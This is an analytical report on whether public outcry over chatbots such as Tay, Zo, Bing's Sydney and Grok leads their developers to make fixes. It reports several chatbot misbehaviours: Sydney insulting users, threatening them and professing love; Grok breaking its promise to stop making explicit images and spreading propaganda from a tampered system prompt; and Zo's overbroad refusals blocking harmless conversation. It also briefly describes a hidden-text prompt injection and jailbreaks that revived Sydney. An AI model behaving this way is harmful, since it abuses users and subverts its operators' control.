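# Public blame of misbehaving chatbots as pressure on their developers

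## What does it mean to blame a chatbot in public?

To blame a chatbot in public is to openly direct anger or criticism at a conversational computer program, or openly refuse to keep using it, after it has produced something offensive or harmful. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, a program that writes replies using statistical patterns learned from a vast body of text. The best-known cases are Tay, which Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016; Sydney, a persona (a consistent character) of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023; and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Each time, people aimed much of their anger at the program, and the company changed something afterwards.

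In January 2026, for example, X users were asking Grok to edit photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, found such pictures of herself and replied to them on X, tagging Grok and writing that she did not consent. She told Nolan (2026), in *Elon Musk ex Ashley St. Clair says she’s considering legal action*, that Grok acknowledged her objection but kept producing pictures that "only got more explicit". On 9 January, most X users found that they needed a paid subscription to make images with Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). CP24's *Mother of Elon Musk’s son sues his xAI over AI-deepfake images* (2026) reported that xAI confirmed on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people in revealing clothing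 on X.

Nolan also reported that by 6 January the British regulator Ofcom had made urgent contact with xAI, and India's IT ministry had given X 72 hours to remove unlawful material and tighten its safeguards. We cannot tell from the order of events whether St. Clair's post, the many other complaints or the regulators prompted the company to act.

### Blame that is deserved and blame that is useful

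Philosophers disagree about whether blame is a judgment, an emotion, a change in a relationship or a protest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) starts with a broad formula that covers all of these views, in which blame is a reaction to something bad about a person or their behaviour. Altehenger and Menges adopt much the same formula in *The point of blaming AI systems*, with examples that range from open anger to silent resentment to calmly de-friending someone on social media. This report follows them and uses "blame" to mean a negative reaction to the conduct of a person or chatbot, whether that reaction is anger, criticism or withdrawal. An outcry is blame from many people at once, in the press and on social media. Withdrawal is easy to overlook, but a user who cancels a subscription in disgust is also blaming the chatbot, and the company loses the money even if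 the user never complains.

Blaming something can also mean only naming it as a cause, as when we blame a hurricane for a wrecked harbour. Talk about chatbots tends to mix this sense with moral reproach, as Banks (2025) found in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, which draws on interviews with 28 non-experts. Banks distinguishes functional badness (the chatbot is broken or performs poorly) from moral badness (it has violated a norm), and notes that people slide from one to the other, for instance when they take a missing answer for a refusal. One participant complained that Microsoft's assistant Copilot "feels very needy", describing software design as if it were character. Participants seldom mentioned bad behaviour when asked what language models are and how they work. They mentioned it far more when judging specific mock conversations, such as one in which a chatbot told a discouraged user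 that they might just be a flop. If we defined blame as moral reproach alone, we would have to sort every angry post into fault report or accusation, a distinction that the people posting often don't make themselves.

One possible justification for blaming a chatbot is that it deserves blame. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on most accounts only an agent that can reflect, deliberate and decide can deserve blame, which is why nobody thinks a mosquito does. Whether an AI system could ever qualify is disputed. Altehenger and Menges leave that question open but doubt that retribution can work on present systems, because retribution requires that blame hurt its target and these systems plausibly have no painful experiences.

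The other answer is forward-looking blame, which is justified by its good effects on later behaviour, whatever the wrongdoer deserves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* treats this old contrast between effects and desert through utilitarian theories and Kant's. Forward-looking blame depends on the factual claim that later behaviour improves, which evidence can refute, whereas a deserved rebuke stays deserved even if nothing changes. The two justifications can also differ over whom to blame. People at xAI may deserve blame that Grok cannot, and whether a furious post addressed to Grok does any good is a separate, empirical question.

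### Why the chatbot does not reform itself

A person who is rebuked can take it to heart and act differently next time, but a chatbot in public use normally cannot. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a given text, and conversations with users do not change them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which the company trains the model, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and releases it. The company may collect feedback from users, but it uses that feedback in a separate round of training, then tests the new version and releases it in place of the old one. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that features that seem to let a chatbot remember its users store notes from earlier chats in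 a database and supply them to the model as text, leaving the model itself unchanged.

Grok complicates this slightly, because on X it can read a post addressed to it and reply. In early January 2026, users posted variations on a notice telling Grok "I DO NOT authorize you" to edit their photographs. PiunikaWeb (2026) pointed out that the bot has no authority over account settings and cannot enforce an agreement made with it in a post. St. Clair's experience is consistent with this. She said in a CBS interview, which Landers, Cuevas and Craig excerpted for the American broadcaster PBS, that Grok had replied to her with a promise to stop making the images. Grok most likely broke the promise because the reply was only text generated for one thread and was not included with the next user's request.

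A chatbot's apology is poor evidence that the problem has been fixed. In August 2026 Grok began sending some users paragraphs of gibberish. According to Сизов (2026), in *Grok продовжує надсилати користувачам нісенітниці*, Grok's account on X called this a rare temporary glitch, apologised and advised people to start a new chat, while xAI did not answer a request for comment. Some users got more gibberish after refreshing several times.

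Frozen weights offer some protection against abuse. If a model updated itself on every user's feedback, Transformer observes, ill-intentioned users could easily teach it to be racist, and Tay had roughly this problem. Researchers do want models that keep learning while in use, which they call continual learning. As of July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) still treated how to achieve this as an open question in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*. They wrote that the field was mostly approaching it by managing context, the text available to a model when it answers.

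So people have to make the correction. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that registers the blame directed at it and signals a human supervisor, who weighs the complaints and alters the system's priorities if they seem fair. Something like this does happen, except that the signal usually bypasses the chatbot and goes through journalists, regulators or employees who read the posts. This difference matters because Altehenger and Menges count it in favour of blaming machines that a well-programmed one will not hit back at its critics, as people do, but a company can. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported that xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Reuters reporters asked about Grok's images.

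The people who could make the correction may also work for two different companies. The developer builds and trains the model behind a chatbot, and the deployer offers the chatbot to the public. CP24's *Elon Musk’s Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry* (2026) noted that xAI owns both Grok and X, so for Grok on X the developer and deployer are the same company. A bank that offers a customer-service bot under its own name but uses another company's model is only a deployer. It can rewrite the bot's instructions, but it doesn't control what the model was originally trained on. Some deployers can do slightly more, since Google lets business customers apply small amounts of extra training to its Gemini models. Still, the public can easily blame a company that can't make the deeper repairs.

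### What a company can change

Companies seldom publish how long each kind of change takes them, so the times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Part | What it is | Speed | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Rules about who may use a feature, where and how often | Hours to days | The model stays as it was; fewer people can trigger the fault |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, written by the company, that the chatbot receives before the user's message | Minutes to days | Steers every conversation that includes it, though users can often word their way around it |
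| Web search | The pages and posts that the chatbot looks up while answering | Hours to days | Alters the material for an answer and leaves the model's habits alone |
| Output filter | A separate check that blocks or replaces an answer before the user sees it | Days to weeks | Stops what its makers thought to look for |
| Fine-tuning | Further training that changes how an already trained model tends to respond | Days to months, with testing | Alters the model's behaviour itself, sometimes only in a narrow range of situations |
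| Training data | The text and images from which the model first learns | Months | Deepest, but usually means training a new model |
| Release approval | The tests and sign-offs that a new version must pass | Weeks to set up | Does nothing to the current version; can catch faults in the next |

Developers make most quick changes outside the model. xAI's first move in January 2026 was to limit use, and such limits can be narrow. Bloomberg Government reported that free users of X lost image generation, while the standalone Grok app still offered it without a subscription.

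Changes to the model itself are slower partly because of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite old knowledge. A developer therefore can't train the model only on the lesson the public wants it to learn. It has to mix the new examples with old ones, or leave the model's existing weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones. Transformer compares the second method to a sticky note in a cookbook. The method takes little computation and works for small changes, but not for teaching the model a very different subject.

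How much of a chatbot has to change to fix a fault depends on the cause, which outsiders can usually only guess. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told PBS she suspected that extremist material in the training data played some part in Grok's earlier antisemitic posts. If she is right, a new line in the system prompt might suppress the posts without removing the tendency that produced them. If the fault came from a line already in the system prompt, deleting that line might be enough.

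### Three links between blame and correction

Public blame corrects a chatbot only if the outcry reaches the company, the company changes something relevant to the fault, and the change lasts. Even if each step had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, all three would happen only about half the time.

Public blame reaches a company when people with the power to change the chatbot treat the outcry as a reason to act, not merely when someone there sees the posts. The best evidence of this would be internal messages, court filings or staff testimony. A public statement that names the complaints is weaker evidence, because companies like to appear responsive and may have already planned the fix. If a company knew about a fault for months and acted only once the public was angry, the anger probably mattered.

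Other possible causes of a fix also need to be ruled out, and its details sometimes help. Landers and colleagues reported X's announcement that it would block the images of people in revealing clothing in places where the law prohibits them. Tying the restriction to local law suggests that the company was considering lawyers and regulators at least as much as angry users. Pfefferkorn, in the same broadcast, credited both regulatory and public pressure for xAI's gradual tightening of restrictions, though she said she couldn't see Grok's internal safety systems.

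Outsiders can more easily check whether the change was relevant. Ideally, the company says which part it altered, and someone independent puts the same requests to the chatbot before and after. Reuters reporters ran the second half of this test after X announced its curbs. The Irish Examiner reported that Grok's public account was producing fewer sexualised pictures, but that the chatbot still made them on request, even after the reporters warned that the people shown would be humiliated. Testing only the public account would have wrongly suggested that the problem was fixed.

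A change lasts if the fault stays away. Only repeated testing can establish that, and it has to be done months later, on the models that replace the current one, and with requests slightly different from those that caused the scandal. A recurrence is the return of the same or a closely similar fault after a company says it has fixed it. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes recurrence as close to routine in AI systems generally, with staff patching the prompt, closing the ticket and eventually seeing the same class of mistake again. This is a practitioner's impression, and no count supports it. A lack of new headlines is poor evidence that a fault is gone, since reporters and users tend to stop testing a chatbot once interest in the story fades.

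## What did Microsoft change after the outcries over Tay and Sydney?

Unlike most chatbots in public use, Tay learned from its users. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 as entertainment for Americans aged 18 to 24, and gave it the voice of a teenage girl. According to Microsoft's description, which Hobson relayed on his blog, the staff who built Tay included improvisational comedians and worked mainly from public data that they had anonymised and filtered. After the launch, Tay was also trained on the tweets people sent it. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* describes this as crowdsourcing, which spared Microsoft the cost of preparing other data by hand. Microsoft also used it as a selling point, and Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

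### Tay's day on Twitter

The easiest way to make Tay post something vile was to tell it to repeat after you. Tay would then post your words under its own name, which required no learning. A Washington Post article reproduced in the AI Incident Database traced many of the worst tweets to this function. Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* treats it as something Microsoft programmed, but Microsoft never said publicly whether it had built the function in or Tay had picked it up.

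Tay also reused what people had told it. *A.I. & Trust*, a University of Texas case study from Ethics Unwrapped, describes a user tweeting to Tay that Jews had probably carried out the September 11 attacks. Tay was soon posting this as fact. When another user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, though nobody had dictated that reply. *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (Scherer, 2016) describes the same progression from repeating trolls' remarks to making similar ones without a prompt.

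A company can switch off a repeat function quickly, but to deal with material a bot has absorbed, it has to retrain the bot or put a person in charge of what the bot keeps. Lauren Kunze, head of the chatbot company Pandorabots, told Quartz that her firm's bots store details within a single conversation but keep nothing beyond it until a human supervisor approves it. She said users of the message board 4chan had organised several attempts to corrupt one of those bots, Mitsuku, and had failed each time.

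Microsoft had no such check on Tay, or none that worked. Scherer noted that Tay sent nearly 100,000 tweets in less than a day. That is roughly 100 a minute over the 16 hours it was online. Microsoft spent hours deleting the worst of them, but at that rate no team could have read every tweet before it went out. Tay finally posted that it needed sleep after so many conversations (Snopes, 2016), and Microsoft took it offline.

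### Who got the blame for Tay

In its first statements, on Thursday 24 March, Microsoft said little about its own role in Tay's tweets. It told Business Insider that Tay was a machine learning project, that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", and that it was making adjustments. A spokesperson was blunter in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016), attributing the tweets to "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills".

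On Friday Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the company was "deeply sorry", had made a "critical oversight", and took full responsibility for not foreseeing that this could happen. He still called the episode a "coordinated attack" on a vulnerability. He also wrote that the tweets did not represent how Microsoft had designed Tay, which is hard to accept, because Tay was built to copy users and so copied hateful ones.

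The philosopher David Gunkel thought the apology was evasive. In a radio commentary, he argued that Microsoft had first blamed its users and then taken responsibility only for failing to anticipate the outcome, which left Tay at fault for the hate speech. He compared the company to a parent apologising for a badly behaved daughter. Gunkel overstates this a little, since Lee's text does not blame Tay. But he is right that Lee took responsibility for poor foresight and did not criticise the decision to let strangers teach the bot.

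Lee also attributed Microsoft's confidence to XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which had some 40 million users and had gone well. Tay was an attempt to find out whether something similar would appeal to Americans. That November, Microsoft confirmed that XiaoIce filtered certain topics but would not say whether these included politically sensitive ones (Lui, 2016, *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics*). If those filters were already in place when Microsoft planned Tay, XiaoIce's clean record was weaker evidence than Lee implied of how a bot with fewer restrictions would fare on American Twitter.

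Headline writers mostly blamed the trolls or the bot. Scherer, who collected a sample of stories that week, found that the coverage focused overwhelmingly on the people who had talked to Tay rather than on its designers. The Washington Post's headline was "Trolls turned Tay, Microsoft's fun millennial AI bot, into a genocidal maniac". Fortune (2016) named 4chan and 8chan as the source of many of the pranksters, while the headline on Ingram's article, in the same magazine, described the chatbot itself as turning into a racist. Scherer conceded that most of the stories in his sample stated or implied, further down, that Microsoft should have foreseen this. Some individuals blamed Microsoft directly. Ingram quoted the journalist Jeremy Merrill, who asked how Microsoft had managed to release Tay without thinking about the problem, and the game developer Zoe Quinn, whom Tay had called a whore.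 Quinn wrote that designers who don't ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed.

So even a headline that blamed Tay or the trolls embarrassed Microsoft, whose name was usually in it. It is less clear whether the embarrassment caused the withdrawal. Microsoft pulled Tay before much of the press coverage had appeared, and the bot's calls for genocide were reason enough to switch it off. Microsoft's change of tone between Thursday and Friday looks more like a response to criticism, since nothing about Tay's behaviour had changed in the meantime, but Lee may also have needed a day to find out what had gone wrong.

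### From Tay to Zo

Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft was confident that it could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later, on 30 March, Tay came back online. Microsoft said it had released the bot inadvertently during testing. Tay posted some tweets about drugs, then got stuck in a loop, repeating a message several times a second to more than 200,000 followers until Microsoft took it down again. This was a failure of release control and had little to do with trolls. The testing suggests that Microsoft was still trying to repair Tay, but the company never publicly relaunched it.

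Tay's successor, Zo, appeared in December 2016 on the messaging app Kik. Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism* reports that, when asked whether Hillary Clinton was a crook, Zo replied that politics was "something you're not supposed to casually discuss". It also refused to talk about Brexit or Black Lives Matter. After it had turned down politics four times, the reporter asked what it wanted to talk about, and it suggested who invented the first pickle.

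Microsoft had already used topic blocks in XiaoIce and Tay. Tay, for example, gave safe, canned answers about Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police had killed in 2014. With Zo, the company extended the blocks to politics, religion and many other topics. It also launched Zo on Kik, a messaging app with a mid-sized user base, before bringing it to other platforms, including Twitter. Entrepreneur linked the choice of Kik directly to the Tay debacle. Unlike a tweet, an offensive reply in a private chat reaches only one person unless that person shares it. This limits the damage from a fault but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the fault is gone.

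The blocks sometimes failed. In 2017 BuzzFeed News got Zo to call the Qur'an "very violent" and to give an opinion on the death of Osama bin Laden. Microsoft said it had corrected the errors.

Zo's word filters also stopped a good deal of harmless conversation. A Quartz writer who had checked in on Zo for more than a year published the results in 2018. When she wrote "I get bullied sometimes", Zo replied sympathetically and asked what had happened. When she wrote that she sometimes got bullied for being Muslim, Zo replied that it had no interest in discussing religion. It rebuffed her when she mentioned that a song had played at her bar mitzvah, but did not do so when she mentioned church on Sunday. If a user persisted with a blocked subject, Zo left the chat. The writer's explanation was that Microsoft had guarded against a repeat of the Tay scandal by blocking words, and had thereby shut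 out the people those words describe. This is plausible, because most of the blocked words matched subjects that trolls had used against Tay. Microsoft told Quartz that it used "checks and balances to protect [Zo] from exploitation", but declined to say why "bar mitzvah" set off a refusal.

Shortly after Quartz asked Microsoft for comment, Zo began reacting somewhat less strongly to a few terms. When the Quartz writer mentioned Jews or Arabs, it tried to change the subject, though it still eventually left the conversation. In the writer's long record of chats with Zo, its replies to such words had hardly changed over the preceding year, which makes this better evidence of outside pressure than most before-and-after stories about chatbots. But the testing was informal and done by one person, and Microsoft said it was continually refining Zo's boundaries.

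### Sydney's hostile conversations

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft opened a chatbot inside its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, developed by OpenAI. Its internal code name, "Sydney", still appeared in the system prompt, which Microsoft (2023) calls the "metaprompt". The prompt included an instruction not to disclose the name, but users got the chatbot to reveal it within days.

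By 13 February, users were also posting screenshots of hostile replies. The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023) collected several. In the best known, someone asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing, and the chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that the user's phone had a virus and added, "You have not been a good user." In another, it begged the user not to leave.

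Journalists then got worse responses. WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’* (2023) recounts how the chatbot complained to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press about past news coverage of its errors, called him short, ugly and overweight, and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. In a two-hour conversation with Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, it called itself Sydney, wrote that it was in love with him and insisted that he did not really love his wife. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake, it gave him sensible advice and then went back to declaring its love.

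Microsoft said that long chats confuse the model. Jordi Ribas, the vice president in charge of search, wrote that they could produce answers "in a tone that we did not intend" (Mollman 2023, *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*). This explanation has a sound technical basis, because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far. Once a chat has turned into a quarrel or a romance, the most natural continuation is more of the same. But this explains only when the fault appeared, not why the model had such hostile material to draw on. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told NPR, in a story carried by WHYY, that the training data seemed to include some dark corners of the internet.

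### The turn limits and what became of them

On Friday 17 February, ten days after the launch, Microsoft capped chats at five turns per session and 50 per day. A turn is one message from the user together with Bing's reply. After the fifth turn the user had to start a new session, which cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* quotes Microsoft's data showing that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. The cap therefore made little difference to most users. The 1% figure also gives some reason to doubt the claim by Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, that the disturbing chats were "literally a handful of examples". By then he put the number of testers at a million. If each of them had held one conversation, about 10,000 conversations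 would have reached 50 messages, and Microsoft did not say how many of those had gone wrong.

Microsoft also stopped Bing from discussing certain subjects. In South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered Bing ends chat when asked about feelings* (2023), a Bloomberg reporter described thanking Bing for being cheerful. Bing then suggested some follow-up questions, including how it felt about being a search engine. When he clicked on that one, Bing replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. He asked whether he had said something wrong and got several blank responses. Mentioning the name Sydney had the same effect. As with Zo, Microsoft had blocked a topic without regard to context.

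The evidence that the outcry caused these changes is better than it is for Tay's withdrawal. The hostile screenshots began circulating on 13 February, and the caps came four days later, aimed at the long chats that people had been complaining about. A Microsoft spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had updated the service several times "in response to user feedback" and was addressing many of the concerns. NPR reported that the incidents had put Microsoft's executives on high alert. None of this shows whether Microsoft was responding to public anger or to the private feedback that a company expects to collect in a preview, and Mehdi said that Microsoft had expected to find some scenarios where things went wrong. But Microsoft probably would not have rewritten the rules of a flagship product in its second week if it had been following its own timetable.

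Microsoft began loosening the limits five days after imposing them, by Search Engine Land's count. It raised them to six turns a session and 60 a day, and said it planned to allow 100 a day. It also announced that users would be able to choose "Precise", "Balanced" or "Creative" replies. Many testers had disliked the restrictions, and Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness* reported that some thought the bot's eccentricities made it interesting. Microsoft eventually allowed 30 turns a session, six times the original cap.

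The company may have felt able to do this because it had improved the model, or simply because it judged that the press had moved on, in which case the fault could have remained. In June 2023, Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses* described the chatbot as "in a much better place" than at launch. That is a reviewer's impression rather than a test result, but ordinary users do seem to have met the hostile persona much less often.

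Users who tried to reach Sydney could still do so. Cristiano Giardina's website Bring Sydney Back contained a message in an invisible font colour that overrode Microsoft's system prompt and made the chatbot answer as Sydney. In February 2024, a year after the first outcry over Sydney, users circulated prompts that led the same service, by then renamed Copilot, to threaten them and encourage suicide. Many of them said that Sydney had returned. Microsoft said that these users had deliberately bypassed its safety filters and that nobody would see such replies when using Copilot as intended. In August 2024, Microsoft removed the Creative mode, through which users could still reach the version of the model that contained Sydney.

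Microsoft's defence has some merit, since a chatbot that threatens people only after they try to provoke it is less dangerous than one that does so during a dispute about a cinema listing. We can reasonably call the episode a partial recurrence, because the behaviour was very similar but took more effort to produce. It is also consistent with the effect of the caps, which had kept users away from the conditions in which Sydney appeared but left the model able to produce it. Separately, Sydney's transcripts had spread across the web, where later models could learn from them.

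### The complaints of November 2022

Users had reported much the same behaviour before the press noticed it. On 23 November 2022 a user named Deepa Gupta wrote on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had become rude after being compared with a robot called Sophia. When Gupta threatened to report it, the chatbot replied, "No one will listen to you or believe you," and added, "You are irrelevant and doomed." The complaint drew little attention for three months.

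Mollman noted that Fortune could not confirm that the quoted replies were authentic, but they closely resemble those of February. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* cites a second user, who said he had access from the second week of December to the first week of January and posted a reply that ended, "You are human, and I am bot." According to Semafor, another user wrote that the bot "either needs to be removed or fixed completely". A customer service representative answered that she was not sure she understood and asked whether this was a Bing issue. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that the complaints were already on record when Microsoft announced the new Bing.

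The thread became news only on 20 February 2023, when Ben Schmidt, a designer at the cartography firm Nomic, found it and posted about it. Microsoft would not comment on Gupta's exchange but confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020 with earlier models. It said that what it learned there had helped inform the new Bing.

Who at Microsoft knew about the complaints is disputed. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge of web services, tweeted on 19 February that a year of running Sydney in several markets had produced "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. He later conceded that his team's analysis seemed to have missed a few complaints. By his account, the complaints never got past the support desk. Semafor was inclined to excuse executives for not reading a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots tend to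 misbehave.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave Roose (2024) a different account. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint deployment safety board, which was supposed to review new models for serious risks before release. Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had tested a version of Bing containing an early GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and did nothing to stop the wider launch. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said that Bing had run a "small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of what became GPT-4. He confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said that approval came later.

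Shaw's reversal confirms that the test happened and that it skipped the review. What the board did with the reports is still uncertain, because Kokotajlo's account is secondhand. Another former OpenAI researcher, Jacob Hilton, lends it some support. He described the matter as "kind of completely ignored", according to the Indian outlet Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker's reporting. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, says that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not told OpenAI's own board of directors about the unapproved test.

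The events of November and February look like a natural experiment, because the company, the code name and the style of abuse were the same both times. The abuse in November got no publicity, and Microsoft is not known to have changed anything in the 76 days before it launched the product to a far larger public. In February the abuse was widely publicized, and Microsoft imposed new limits within four days.

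The two situations differed in other ways, however. Only a handful of users complained in November, while many did in February, and a company might reasonably wait for more than a few posts before changing a product. Microsoft also had far more at stake in February, when the new Bing was its challenge to Google. It may have made unannounced changes over the winter, though if so they did not stop the hostility. And since Bing had mixed the new model in with older ones, outsiders can't be sure which one Gupta was talking to. We also know about Gupta's post only because Sydney later became notorious. If Microsoft quietly fixed other faults after forum complaints, nobody would have gone back to look for those threads.

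Publicity puts pressure on executives and also tells them things they did not know. If Parakhin's account is right, the November complaints failed because they never reached anyone who could act on them, and the press informed those people in February, as Microsoft's support desk should have done in November. If Kokotajlo's is right, people with a duty to act did have the reports but responded only after public embarrassment. Both could be true of different parts of the two companies. Either way, a complaint through Microsoft's own channel did not bring a visible correction, and a public outcry was quickly followed by one. Two episodes are not enough to show how much of the difference came from pressure and how much from information.

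### Did Tay's lessons reach the Sydney launch?

Microsoft's leaders said they had learned from Tay. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said it had greatly influenced how the company approached AI. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, later called it a catalysing event on the podcast Hard Fork in February 2023, the month of the Bing launch, and said Microsoft had had to solve all of these problems to avoid similar mistakes.

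Microsoft changed its internal practices between the two launches. It adopted a set of AI principles, and in 2022 its Office of Responsible AI published a 27-page document on how to apply them across the company's products. Its joint safety board with OpenAI dates from 2021, according to the statement that Microsoft (2023) prepared for the British government's AI safety summit. Before the new Bing came out, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that researchers, engineers and policy experts had studied its potential harms together and built ways to measure them. It is harder to show that Tay led to any of these changes. The evidence is what executives said afterwards, and many companies that had no similar incident adopted AI principles in the same years.

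Tay failed because it learned from what strangers typed. Sydney did not retrain itself on users' messages, so trolls could not have taught it slurs to repeat to everyone else. Microsoft may deserve only modest credit for this, because large language models of that generation had frozen weights anyway. The company also controlled access more carefully, using a waiting list instead of an open Twitter account.

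In 2016 Lee described the Tay episode as an attack by malicious users. That diagnosis may have limited what Microsoft learned, because a developer who accepts it will prepare for malicious users. Sydney turned hostile with a person looking for a film, with another who had compared it to a robot, and with journalists who were probing it but wished Microsoft no particular harm. Topic blocks and defences against trolls would not have prevented that. No document shows that the 2016 diagnosis shaped the testing in 2023, but such an influence would help explain why, as Mehdi told NPR, Microsoft did not expect people to have hours-long personal conversations with the chatbot.

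Microsoft still believed after Tay that a company has to test chatbots on the public. Lee had written in his apology that getting AI right meant testing it with many people, "often in public forums". Seven years later Mehdi defended the Bing launch by saying that a company can find only so much in a laboratory, and Scott told Roose that his conversation with Sydney had brought up things that would be "impossible to discover in the lab". Nadella told Wired, in an interview quoted by HKCERT, that "we couldn't do all the alignment in the lab".

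This is reasonable as a general claim but a weak excuse for Sydney. Narayanan, who thought that Microsoft had released Bing irresponsibly, accepted that a company that tries to anticipate every interaction may lose to its competitors. But Microsoft had already tested the chatbot outside the laboratory, on users in India, and some of them had reported the behaviour that Scott described as undiscoverable. Such testing helps only if somebody reads the results and can delay the launch. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft to slow down, specifically mentioning inaccurate or bizarre responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*.

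The two episodes differed most in how much embarrassment Microsoft was prepared to bear. It withdrew Tay within a day and never publicly relaunched it, but it kept Bing running under restrictions, began to lift them within a week, and said through Mehdi that it did not regret the release. Tay had been an experiment with little money at stake. Bing was competing with Google, and Nadella had told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance.

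## What did xAI change after the outcries over Grok's extremist posts?

Like Tay, Grok answers people in public. Anyone on X can tag it under a post to ask whether something is true, and it often replies in the thread in under 450 characters, according to PolitiFact (Czopek, 2025). Between February 2025 and August 2026, Grok's text replies caused at least six public scandals. Because xAI both developed and deployed Grok, it could repair any part of the system each time.

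### An instruction to protect Musk

In February 2025, days after xAI released its Grok 3 model, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and told it to show its reasoning. They found that its system prompt instructed it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this on X. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin blamed an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI and had changed the prompt without asking anyone. He said Musk had not been involved.

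Babuschkin also gave unusually direct evidence that the complaints caused the fix, writing, "Once people pointed out the problematic prompt we immediately reverted it." He was also admitting that nobody at xAI had caught the change first.

He added that the system was working as it should. He was partly right, because users found the line by reading Grok's prompt, which xAI let them see. But one employee had been able to rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone, and deleting the line did not prevent another employee from doing the same.

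### "White genocide" in answers about baseball

The next fault came 80 days later, on 14 May, when Grok began inserting remarks about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa into answers about baseball, animals and taxes. Czopek quotes a reply to someone who had asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok did not mention baseball. It called the genocide claim "highly debated", then added that South African courts had described the idea as imagined. Grok seems to have been following an instruction to raise the subject while still drawing on what it had learned about it in training.

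On 15 May, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It also promised constant monitoring so that it could respond faster to problems its automated systems missed.

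Outsiders could partly check this explanation. State of Digital Publishing describes researchers who began their questions to Grok with instructions to treat the genocide claim as true and to cite a South African protest chant. Grok then inserted propaganda on the subject into replies about baseball statistics and how often HBO had changed its name. An added instruction is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but the experiment could not show who had added the original one or whether a superior had approved it.

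xAI did not name the person. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* connected the episode with February's and noted that people had long asked whether Musk or his lieutenants were meddling with Grok's answers. Musk was promoting the genocide claim himself that month, which made the question hard to avoid but does not answer it. What we can say is that February's weakness had returned. Someone had again changed the prompt without permission, and xAI promised a review process only after the second scandal.

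In the same week, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. That explanation is harder to believe, because an instruction about South Africa would not obviously make a chatbot doubt the Holocaust unless it also told Grok to distrust mainstream accounts in general.

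### Sixteen hours in July

Musk had been complaining that Grok parroted the mainstream media, and on Friday 4 July 2025 he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Over the weekend, xAI added instructions to Grok's published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as those claims were well substantiated.

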